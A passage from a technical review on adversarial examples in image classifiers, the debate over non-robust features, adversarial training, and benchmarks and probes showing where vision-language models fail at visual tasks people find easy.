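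Random noise reduces accuracy much less than perturbations designed to cause errors. On handwritten digits, designed perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly.

Some perturbations also transferred, meaning that they fooled networks other than the one they were computed for. When perturbations were swapped between two digit classifiers that differed only in size, one classifier got 6.6% of the pictures wrong and the other 20.3%. Somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors. Some perturbations also worked on networks trained on entirely different pictures of digits, so they could not be just an accident of one network's training. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the perturbed pictures lie in rare "pockets" among the possible images. According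 to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), later work counts against this idea because it found that the perturbed pictures form dense regions instead of isolated points.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose a classifier computes its score for "mug" by multiplying each of n input numbers xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adding up the products. If somebody changes each input by an amount ηᵢ, the new score is

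w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η,

so the shift is w·η, the sum of all the products wᵢηᵢ. If no change may exceed ε, each product is largest when ηᵢ is +ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one, which makes it ε|wᵢ|. The largest possible shift is therefore

ε·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·n·m,

where m is the average absolute weight. For the photograph of the mug, n = 150,528. With ε = 1/255, a single brightness level, the shift is 150,528/255, or about 590 times m. No pixel has changed by more than the smallest step the file can record.

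If the sign of each change is random, most of the products cancel. For weights of equal size, the typical shift is then ε·m·√n, or about 1.5 times m. Noise therefore does much less harm than a computed change of the same size, and the gap widens as the number of pixels grows.

Because a neural network consists largely of weighted sums, Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to behave almost linearly near any given picture. They tested this by altering pictures with a quick calculation that treats the network as linear. On handwritten digits, they allowed changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range. People can still read the altered digits easily because the originals are nearly pure black and white. The network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The error rate of a truly linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when its digits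 were altered.

The explanation does not hold exactly for deep networks. A network that sets negative sums to zero is linear only within small regions of the space of possible images. For the explanation to hold exactly, a picture and its perturbed version would have to lie in the same region, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path between them crosses many regions, more than a path in a random direction does. Small effects may still add up along such a path, which would explain why the quick calculation works so well. But the derivation takes the weights as given, so it does not explain why training makes a network sensitive to these directions.

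### Training on pictures with seemingly wrong labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks are sensitive to these patterns because the patterns help them classify images. On this view, ordinary photographs contain faint regularities that mean nothing to people but predict the correct label, and training a network only for accuracy does not stop it from using them.

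They defined a feature as any function f that computes a number from a picture x. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an adversary changes every picture in the most damaging permitted way, so that

E[min y·f(x + δ)] > 0,

where E is the average over pictures and the minimum is over all permitted changes δ. A useful feature that fails this condition is "non-robust".

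Ilyas and colleagues ran their main experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories. For each training picture, they chose a new category, perturbed the picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to that category, and changed the label to match. A picture of a deer, for example, might receive a faint "dog" perturbation and the label "dog". To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set from scratch and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

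In one version they chose the new category at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that every deer became a "dog", for example, and every dog a "frog". They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
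| Perturbed pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is lower but more informative, because everything visible about a dog in that training set predicts "frog". A network that had learned from the visible animal would therefore answer "frog" for an ordinary dog. A network that answers "dog" must have learned the faint pattern that came with that label in training, and the same pattern must occur in ordinary photographs of dogs. The perturbation had therefore added something that helps to predict the category in ordinary photographs.

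This would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The original network's perturbations most often fooled the designs that learned most from those pictures.

### Replies to the experiment

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, used it to label the training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 that it mislabeled. A new network trained only on these pictures and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test. Wallace views both experiments as forms of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs.

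In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, the original team, accepted much of this. They suggested that Wallace's first network might have labeled a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green, and that the second network then learned to associate green with frogs. But Wallace's labels depended on how the first network classified each picture. Ilyas and colleagues chose theirs at random or by category before changing the picture, so information about the network's tendencies could enter the training data only through the perturbation.

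In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) checked whether the perturbations had also slightly strengthened robust features. A simple classifier limited to robust features scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test, well above guessing, when trained on the randomly relabelled pictures, but only 6.8% when trained on those relabelled by the fixed rule. The table's 63.3% for random relabelling therefore overstates what non-robust features can do alone, but Goh found no such problem with the 43.7% for the fixed rule.

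In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations designed to fool one network but not others. They fooled that network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, whereas standard perturbations fooled the new one 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, using a fixed rule to assign the new labels. With the special perturbations, the new network gave the true category for only 2.5% of ordinary test pictures and the category that the rule assigned to the visible object for 75.9%, so it had learned nothing useful from the perturbations. With standard perturbations, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the visible object still had more influence than the faint pattern. When Nakkiran limited the total change to a picture instead of the change to each pixel, the faint pattern had slightly more influence, with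 33.2% for the true category and 27.3% for the rule's category.

Nakkiran also built a task with no faint patterns to find. Every picture was nearly all black or nearly all white, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple rule could withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale where black and white are 2 apart, but after a large network had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered almost all of its answers. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial perturbations arise from useful features, so removing flaws such as memorisation would not remove the vulnerability. The experiments support this narrower claim well, but not the title of the original paper.

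In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how useful non-robust features are. They trained networks on pictures that kept only robust or only non-robust features. Some networks learned from labels, and others used one of three methods that learn from the pictures themselves, for example by filling in hidden patches. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features kept at least 79% of their normal accuracy under every method, while those trained on non-robust features kept only 31% under the worst method. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts for one kind of training than generally useful information about a picture.

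*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a different explanation, based on how networks store features. In this account, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. A perturbation can then slightly activate many overlapping features that together imitate an absent one. In small artificial networks that had to pack 100 features into 20 units, more overlap made the networks more vulnerable, and training against perturbations reduced the overlap. For a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis measured overlap only indirectly and could not change it directly. Their account may be compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues, since the overlapping features could be useful.

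### Small effects on people

If the faint patterns are real regularities in photographs, people might also respond to them a little. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone reported that people could anticipate the labels machines give to adversarial images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this, finding that the agreement between people and machines was weak, partly reflected guesses from colour and similar features, and fell to near chance under better controls. Many of the images also looked plainly strange, so the results are weak evidence about changes that people would not notice.

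Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested much fainter changes. In the experiment with the best controls, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked. For example, one version of an omelette photograph might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose the version that looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and the one that looked more like a truck in others. With changes of 2 to 16 brightness levels, they chose the version perturbed towards the category in the question about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Because their preference depended on the question, they cannot simply have been picking the cleaner or the more distorted picture.

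The effect is small. At a change of 2 levels, people chose the version that matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, where guessing gives 50%. A network not used to compute the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. People also made few mistakes when naming what a single perturbed picture showed, even at 16 levels. In an earlier experiment, 38 people saw pictures briefly, and perturbations of 32 levels raised their error rate by some 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the same perturbations turned upside down. That result is harder to interpret, because changes of this size may have hidden parts of the animal.

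When both versions aimed at the same category, people more often chose the one computed with a vision transformer over the one computed with a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely, which suggests that people were responding to those edges. Human vision and these networks therefore seem to share some sensitivity to faint structure, but people give that structure very little weight when an object is in plain view.

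### How robust networks have become

The main defence is adversarial training. For each training picture, the program first searches for the permitted perturbation that raises the error most, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed version. In symbols, it minimises

E[max L(x + δ, y)],

where L is the error and the maximum is over all permitted changes δ. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error rate on perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, which fits the calculation above, since random changes mostly cancel.

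Researchers now compare networks by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly even after a standard set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, the attacks can usually change each pixel by at most 8/255, or eight brightness levels. The score is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where the standard ones fail. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested 18 networks this way. An ordinary network classified 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. One of the most robust networks, published in 2023, had a robust accuracy of 71.07%. Salvatore and colleagues judged in March 2026 that networks were still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

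Adversarial training needs roughly eleven times the computation of ordinary training if the search for each perturbation takes ten steps and each step needs about as much computation as an ordinary training step. It also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, as one would expect if the network has to give up patterns that help. Robust networks typically have 60 to 70% confidence on CIFAR-10 pictures they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often have 95% or more.

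More training data seems to make models more robust, but slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits the line 55.53 − 3.16·log₁₀(N) to the average success rate of attacks, in per cent, where N is the number of training images. Ten times as many images reduces the success rate by about three percentage points, so increasing ImageNet's 1.3 million images to a billion would lower the fitted rate from about 36% to 27%. The average covers random perturbations, masks and corrupted or restyled pictures, so it does not measure resistance to the worst invisible change. Robustness also depends on factors other than the amount of data, since one transformer trained only on ImageNet did about as well as models trained on far more data, and CLIP models did worse than the line predicts.

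### Do robust networks have more human-like features?

Salvatore and colleagues compared which images networks and people assign to a category. They changed random noise until a network gave it a probability above 90% of belonging to a category such as "cat". For an ordinary network, the result still looked like noise. The same happened with CLIP, even when the caption was a string of random letters.

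They then measured how many independent directions these images vary in. For the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the images varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 directions, while photographs of a single category vary in about 10 to 20. If a network's "cat" images extend in almost every direction, any picture of a dog is close to one of them, which would explain why tiny changes are enough to fool the network. Across the 18 networks, the images for the more robust ones varied in fewer directions, but those for the most robust still varied in about 250. For a few of the more robust networks' categories, including deer, dog and horse, some of the images that began as noise had become recognisable to people.

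This suggests that robustness and human-like features go together, but the evidence is only correlational. The comparison with photographs is also somewhat unfair to the networks. People can recognise a cat in drawings and noisy pictures too, so the images they accept as cats must vary in more ways than the photographs do. Robust training may be one way to get features that people recognise. However, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 21 robust ImageNet classifiers and concluded that robustness does not guarantee that a network will sort pictures into categories as people do.

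### Security and object perception

The worst case matters for security, because an attacker needs only one perturbation that works. A robust accuracy of 71% means that known attacks can cause errors on many pictures. The experiments with random noise show that a camera in ordinary use is very unlikely to produce such a perturbation by chance, so adversarial perturbations probably do not explain why the camera-trap classifiers made more errors in new places.

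Experiments with perturbations too small for people to notice reveal something about how a network identifies a dog. A perturbation that preserves the animal's visible shape, parts and pose hardly affects a person's judgement, but it can completely change an ordinary network's answer, because the network relies partly on patterns that people would not regard as part of a dog's appearance. Training did not penalise this dependence because the patterns predicted the label. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether such patterns are real aspects of the world or artifacts. A pattern that comes from the fine structure of fur is a property of the animal even if nobody can see it, but one that comes from the camera is not.

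A network can be robust without having picked out the object. In the invented data set of mugs and bowls, the handle cue was ±1 and the surface cue ±2. An adversary who may change each value by up to 1.5 can reverse the sign of the handle cue but not that of the surface cue. Adversarial training with this limit would make the program rely on the surface alone. The program would then withstand every permitted perturbation of the training pictures but still call a mug on a cloth a bowl.

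## Tests of vision-language models on tasks people find easy

Vision-language models fail on straightforward questions, such as how many rings a picture shows or where a tangled rope ends, as well as on inputs made to expose particular weaknesses, such as repainted cats and adversarial perturbations. Until recently, leading models struggled even to read a clock with hands, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* (2026). Scores on such questions vary widely from one test to another. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7% on counting in one study and 27.5% in another.

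### Comparisons with people and specialist models

Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) ran the broader study, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*. They tested six general models, including GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 34 visual abilities. The questions came from 55 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Where possible, they compared the best model with people or with a specialist model built for a single visual task. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the six on 32 of the 34 abilities, including all those in the table.

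| Ability | Best general model | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning in flat pictures | 96.0 | People 95.8 |
| Reading text | 98.1 | People 98.0 |
| Object detection | 89.1 | Specialist 78.4 |
| Counting | 82.7 | People 94.0 |
| Depth estimation (error, lower is better) | 0.63 | Specialist 0.44 |
| 3D reconstruction (error, lower is better) | 1.40 | Specialist 0.61 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | Specialist 57.1, people 82.0 |
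| Image restoration (decibels) | 17.7 | Specialist 30.7 |

Rasheed and colleagues conclude that general models do well when a task depends on interpreting a picture and badly when the output has to be exact. The scoring rules may account for part of this contrast. In detection, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the correct box is at least half of their combined area. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width still passes, because the overlap is 2/3 of a box and the combined area is 4/3. In depth estimation, every error in distance counts.

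In image restoration, the model has to recover a clean photograph from a dark, blurred or noisy one. A gap of 13 decibels corresponds to a squared error about twenty times as large. The restored version of one dark photograph of a bowling alley looked believable, but it had five pins in place of four, pins on a lane that had been empty, and different lettering on a banner. A separate image generator drew the picture on Astra's instructions, so the mistakes may not have been Astra's.

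Beating a reference also means less when the reference is weak. Astra scored 73.8 at finding a described object in a three-dimensional scene. The reference, an older general model called Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 46.5, and people scored 95.0.

Rasheed and colleagues also varied how much intermediate reasoning Astra generated before it answered, and whether it could use tools. More reasoning brought spatial reasoning and 3D object detection up to the reference level, but it multiplied the cost by as much as 13, sometimes for only a small improvement. Tools added only 4% to 20% to the cost in the cases they measured. To count objects, for example, the system marked each one with a point and then counted the points.

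### Children's puzzles and tangled ropes

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected puzzles like those in books for young children. They started from textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development, searched the internet for similar pictures, and kept 388 questions after two experts had agreed on each answer. The tasks include matching a figure to its shadow, tracing where a line leads, and counting the blocks in a pile. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7% over three runs, and GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%.

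Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. This comparison is fragile, because 20 points is only four questions and all the children came from one school. The name BabyVision is also misleading, because the test includes mentally folding paper and finding routes on metro maps, tasks very different from those in Spelke's experiments with four-month-olds. Even the adults got only 77.8% of the questions about unfolding cubes right.

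The results for individual puzzles are more informative than the total. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 83.3% on one kind of line-following puzzle but 13.2% on another, so line tracing is evidently not a single skill.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, had a more specific hypothesis. People solve many visual problems by looking repeatedly, using what they have just seen to decide where to look next. A vision-language model usually encodes a picture only once, although it can draw on different patches as it generates its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, ActiveVision, from questions that nobody could answer from a short description of the picture. One task asks for the labels along a rope in the order the rope passes them. Another asks how many patches of fabric have exactly the same shape as a template.

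ActiveVision has 17 tasks with five pictures each, 85 in all, and an answer counts only if it is completely correct. A program generated the layout of each picture, which determined the correct answer, and an image generator then turned the layout into something like a photograph. For example, a set of curves might become ropes on driftwood. Three people took the whole test. Three of the models also took it as coding agents, which could write and run programs to analyse the picture and then inspect the results.

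| | Correct without tools | Correct as a coding agent | Agent's time per picture | Agent's cost per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% | 12.5 min | $2.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% | 14.7 min | $4.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% | 13.9 min | $7.63 |
| People | 96.1% | | | |

People needed about 34 seconds per picture. GPT-5.5 had the best score of the six models without tools, but it got no picture right on 11 of the 17 tasks. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it called the model the new state of the art for vision tasks and mentioned extracting precise numbers from scientific figures and rebuilding a web app's code from screenshots. A model could do well at those tasks and still give only three correct answers out of 85 on ActiveVision.

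The test has too few questions to rank the models reliably. Nine correct answers out of 85 are consistent with a true rate of about 6% to 19%, and three correct answers with a rate of about 1% to 10%. The gap between the models' scores and people's is far too large to be due to chance. The image generator is also unlikely to have spoiled the pictures, since people could still find the answers in them.

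Extra reasoning helped much less than code. From the lowest reasoning setting to the highest, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 2.4% to 10.6%, while its cost per picture rose nearly a hundredfold. At the lowest setting, it did no better with the picture than without it. Fable 5 did not measurably improve at 31 times the cost. Code helped most when a program could crop and measure shapes, and least when the task was to follow a path. On the 25 path-following pictures, the agents got 1, 3 and 10 right, and none of them ever counted the loops in a tangle correctly.

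These scores date from July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. None of the results discussed here cover the newer models GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so current scores may well be higher.

### Three failed questions

**Counting.** One ActiveVision task is to count the areas enclosed by a net of beads and strands, pictured against cobblestones. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.5, chose to calculate the answer from the numbers of strands and beads. In a connected net whose strands meet only at beads, the number of enclosed areas is E − V + 1, where E is the number of strands and V is the number of beads. A triangle, for example, has three of each and encloses one area.

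Codex wrote a program to pick out the beads and strands by colour. The program confused parts of the net with the stones and found 56 beads and 67 strands, which gives 67 − 56 + 1 = 12. The picture has 68 beads and 77 strands, so the correct answer is 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. The formula and arithmetic were right, but the program missed 12 beads and only 10 strands, which made the answer too high by 2. Codex had identified the cracks between the stones as a problem but concluded that the program could separate them from the net.

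**Line tracing.** In a BabyVision puzzle, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. The cup belongs in the blue bin, the newspaper in the yellow one and the core in the green one. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro Preview described a route from the cup to the green bin and another from the core to the blue bin. It then correctly assigned the newspaper to the yellow bin, but only because that was the one left. Chen and colleagues attribute the error to switching lines at crossings. Gemini would have passed a test on the newspaper alone without tracing its line.

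**Comparing distant regions.** Another ActiveVision task shows two panels of silhouettes and asks how many shapes differ between them. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, cropped each pair, enlarged the crops and brightened those from the darker left panel. It then generated cleaned-up outlines to compare. Shadows and creases in the panel became part of the outlines, and poor scaling distorted them further. Some of the errors cancelled out, but Claude Code still counted one differing pair as the same.

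Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent using tools still depends on the model's own vision, because it has to notice when the tools fail. In principle, it can do this by looking at its program's output. In a hedge maze, however, Claude Code converted the picture to black and white, which turned a shadowed piece of hedge into a corridor and produced a route straight through the hedge. Claude Code drew the route over the maze, examined the drawing, and wrongly reported that the route never crossed a hedge.

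Across the test, the models without tools kept making the same kinds of mistake. They undercounted, and missed a larger share when there was more to count. On tasks that ask for an ordered list of points along a path, they usually went wrong within the first step or two, which shows that they had little skill at following paths. Their scores alone would not show this, because a model with considerable skill can also score low under strict scoring. A model that got each step right 90% of the time would complete only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of six-step paths.

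When asked to list where two panels differed, the models tended to report no difference. Without extra reasoning, GPT-5.5 missed 73% of the real differences and reported a difference in 21% of the places that matched. At its three highest reasoning settings, it missed every real difference and reported no false ones. More reasoning apparently made it less likely to report differences but no better at detecting them.

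### The usual number instead of the visible one

Many counting errors have a simpler pattern, in which the model gives the usual number for the object, as with the three-legged ostrich that a model said had two legs. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) presented VLMsAreBiased, a benchmark of altered pictures of well-known things, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. Five leading models of the time answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers were those expected for the original. When a bird had a third leg, they counted its legs correctly in about 1% of cases.

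Such expectations can also come from a pattern within the image. Vo and colleagues also drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models often gave the number that the pattern predicted for that cell, although these grids could not have been in their training data. Removing the background from the altered pictures raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, so the background evidently contributed to the errors too.

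Accuracy on some of the questions rose to about 40% with longer reasoning, then fell as the reasoning grew longer still. Vo and colleagues describe the decline as overthinking. But models may also reason for longer about pictures that are harder for them, in which case the difficulty would cause both the longer reasoning and the lower accuracy.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) repeated that study's idea with 16 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. It used 554 pairs of generated pictures, one normal and one with an unusual number of some part, and kept most of the numbers small so that counting would be easy. The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these scores are based on the majority vote of 25 people per picture, and one person alone would probably do somewhat worse.

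When the models miscounted the parts of an object in an altered picture, about 77% of their wrong answers were the number the object usually has. If the models had simply been bad at counting, their errors should have been more spread out. They gave the usual number far more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of cases) than when there was an extra one (22% to 36%). When a dog's fourth leg doesn't show in an ordinary photograph, it is nearly always behind something, so "four" is a sensible guess, but it is wrong for a picture in which the leg is plainly absent.

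Alzahrani and colleagues then tested what triggers the usual answer. Calling a parrot "the animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the parrot from the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. So did a warning that some images were altered and that the model should count only what it saw. Most of these runs had reasoning switched off, which may make the models look worse than they would in normal use, but switching it on for four models raised their average accuracy by only 3.8 points.

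### Why GPT-6 Astra has two counting scores

The score of 27.5% comes from *HumanSightBench*, which Su, Lin and colleagues published in November 2026. They describe its 2,876 short-answer questions as easy for people by construction and hard for models by evaluation, and both properties affect the scores.

Su and colleagues required every question to be clear, to have a single answer that the picture alone supports, and to be impossible to answer from the text. Three adults then had to answer it independently within 60 seconds. If any of them disagreed, the team checked the question and revised or dropped it unless the disagreement was an isolated mistake. Finally, the team removed questions that models already answered reliably. They do not report which models they used, what threshold they applied or how many questions they removed.

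Removing questions that models find easy can greatly lower a model's score. Suppose a model answers 827 of 1,000 counting questions correctly, or 82.7%. If the makers of a test remove 761 of those 827 questions because models find them too easy, and keep all 173 that the model got wrong, its score falls to 66 out of 239, or 27.6%, although the model has not changed.

The two real tests started from different questions, so removal is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Rasheed and colleagues drew on existing benchmarks, including VLMsAreBiased and two collections of counting questions, PixMo-Count and CountQA, but they report only one overall score for counting. Su and colleagues gathered new pictures and, for some kinds of question, looked for material on which they had seen models fail.

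One of their questions asks how many rings are exactly the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer is 106, but in an earlier round of testing Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. Large counts like this are much harder for models. In CounterCount, accuracy on the altered pictures was 69% when the correct answer was two, but 20% when it was seven or more. The ring question may also be hard for people, who would have to find nearly two rings per second to count all 106 within the time limit.

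The scoring rule, on the other hand, favours the model. HumanSightBench allows three attempts at each question and counts it as solved if any of them is right, whereas BabyVision averages the three runs. Astra solved 36 of the 131 counting questions under the HumanSightBench rule. Its average accuracy would be 9.2% if it got each of those right only once, and 27.5% if it got them right every time. Stricter scoring could therefore only leave the gap to 82.7% unchanged or widen it. A second model judged the answers, which adds a little uncertainty, though recognising a wrong number is easy.

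The choice of questions, including the removal of easy ones, is therefore the most plausible reason for the gap. The effect of removing easy questions cannot be separated from the effect of the rest of the selection without knowing what Su and colleagues removed. The 82.7% figure is probably the better guide to how often Astra miscounts in everyday use, although Rasheed and colleagues also preferred difficult benchmarks. HumanSightBench is more useful for finding what the model still gets wrong, and Su and colleagues warn against reading their scores as rates of everyday error.

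Selection also makes it risky to compare abilities within HumanSightBench. Astra solved 84% of the line-tracing questions, but this is weak evidence that it now finds tracing much easier than counting. There are only 25 such questions, so each is worth four points, and the screening may have removed more easy questions from one group than from the other. The gap between people and models is also partly due to selection, because the makers dropped questions that people found hard and questions that models found easy. ActiveVision's makers chose tasks that they expected to be difficult for models, but a program generated the individual pictures, and nobody removed the ones that models had solved.

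### Ability and cause

A wrong answer shows only that a model failed under the conditions of the test. Fable 5 solved 3 of ActiveVision's pictures without tools and 43 when it could write code, so its performance depends heavily on the tools it is allowed. HumanSightBench's reviewers could zoom in on the pictures, which a model without tools cannot do. Su and colleagues also point out that an error may come from misunderstanding the question, faulty reasoning or the required answer format, even though every question is visually easy for people. Correct answers need the same caution, as Gemini's newspaper shows.

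Chen and colleagues propose a common cause for the failures on BabyVision, which they call the "verbalization bottleneck". They think models translate pictures into language before reasoning about them, and so lose details that are hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of an outline. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,400 similar puzzles by rewarding correct answers. Its overall accuracy rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its accuracy at following lines and paths fell slightly, from 10.8% to 9.6%. They think reasoning in words helps least with such tasks.

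Another of their experiments does not support this explanation. They gave 280 of the puzzles to three image generators, which could draw the solution on the picture instead of describing it. If the main obstacle were putting the picture into words, drawing should have helped, particularly with mazes. The best generator solved 18.3% of the puzzles, and none solved any mazes. This does not refute the explanation, because image generators may have weaknesses of their own.

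Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures on ActiveVision to a lack of repeated, purposeful looking. But their results would look much the same if the vision encoder had lost the fine detail of a rope or an outline at the start, because the model could not recover that detail however often it returned to its image vectors.

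## Measurements of what networks represent about objects

Researchers can train a probe on a vision encoder's output to find out whether the encoder has lost the course of a rope or the edge of a silhouette. They keep the network's weights fixed, run pictures through it and save the numbers from one layer. Then they train a small classifier to predict a known fact about each picture from those numbers, such as whether it contains a pedestrian, and test the classifier on new pictures. If f is the saved list of numbers, the simplest probe computes z = w·f + b and predicts "yes" when z is positive. Training changes only w and b. A probe this simple can do little visual processing, so if it succeeds, the information was probably already in f in an easily usable form.

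### What a probe can establish

Accuracy has to be compared with what guessing would achieve. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) rescaled it as

a′ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the probe's accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing. An accuracy of 60% gives a′ = 0.2 on a yes-or-no question, but 0.5 when there are five possible answers.

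A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. If u were zero, the program that told mugs from bowls would not use the handle at all, yet a probe on its input numbers would still detect the handle perfectly, because h is one of them. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers have to alter the numbers and see whether the output changes.

A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the way researchers summarise a layer can destroy the information. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) tested this on the encoder SigLIP. In the main task, one small target, such as a red triangle, appeared among 10 to 50 other shapes. Some shared its colour and others its shape, so the probe had to determine which colour and shape occurred together.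 Each test used a pair of pictures with different targets, and the probe had to get both right.

The usual method averages the vectors of all 729 patches. If a new target changes only M of N patch vectors, the average moves by M/N of their mean change. A shape 14 pixels wide touches at most four patches here, so M/N is at most about 0.5%, and every other shape in the picture also affects the average. Michalkiewicz and colleagues compared averaging with a probe that learns a weight for each patch and then adds up the weighted vectors. They trained this probe only on the correct answers, without giving it the target's location. A third probe received only the patches on the target. The table gives the share of pairs that each probe got right.

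| | Coloured shapes | Black shapes | Objects in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 2.8% | 25% | 1% |
| Average of all patches | 3.5% | 58.9% | 4.3% |
| Learned weights | 93.5% | 93.7% | 17.0% |
| Target patches only | 99.3% | 97.9% | 33.0% |

On coloured shapes, an ordinary probe would have suggested that the encoder did not represent which colour went with which shape, although the patch vectors contained that information. The results on photographs are less clear. Even the probe that received only the target's patches failed on two-thirds of the pairs, partly because the colour labels were unreliable and many objects had several colours. Most vision-language models receive the separate patch vectors, so averaging the vectors does not explain their errors. Averaging matters more for systems that use a single vector to match a whole picture to a caption.

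### Which patches belong together

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes on pairs of patches. If x and y are the vectors of two patches, their main probe computes

P(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into a probability. The learned matrix W₁ reduces a long vector to a short code. W₂ is the same matrix with the signs of some rows reversed, which ensures that swapping the patches doesn't change the answer. The probe multiplies the two codes entry by entry and adds up the products.

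The multiplication matters, and probes that only added did much worse in the experiment. Suppose a network marks every patch of one mug with +1 and every patch of a second mug with −1. Adding the marks of two patches gives +2 or −2 if they belong to the same mug and 0 if they belong to different mugs, so no single cut-off separates "same" from "different". Multiplying the marks gives +1 for patches of the same mug and −1 for patches of different mugs, so a cut-off at 0 separates them.

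Li and colleagues used photographs in which people had outlined every object. Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6% of the pairs. The last column of the table gives a′, calculated with c = 72.6%.

| Vision transformer | How it was trained | Best accuracy | Corrected for baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | To match altered views of one picture | 90.2% | 0.64 |
| DINOv2-Giant | The same | 88.8% | 0.59 |
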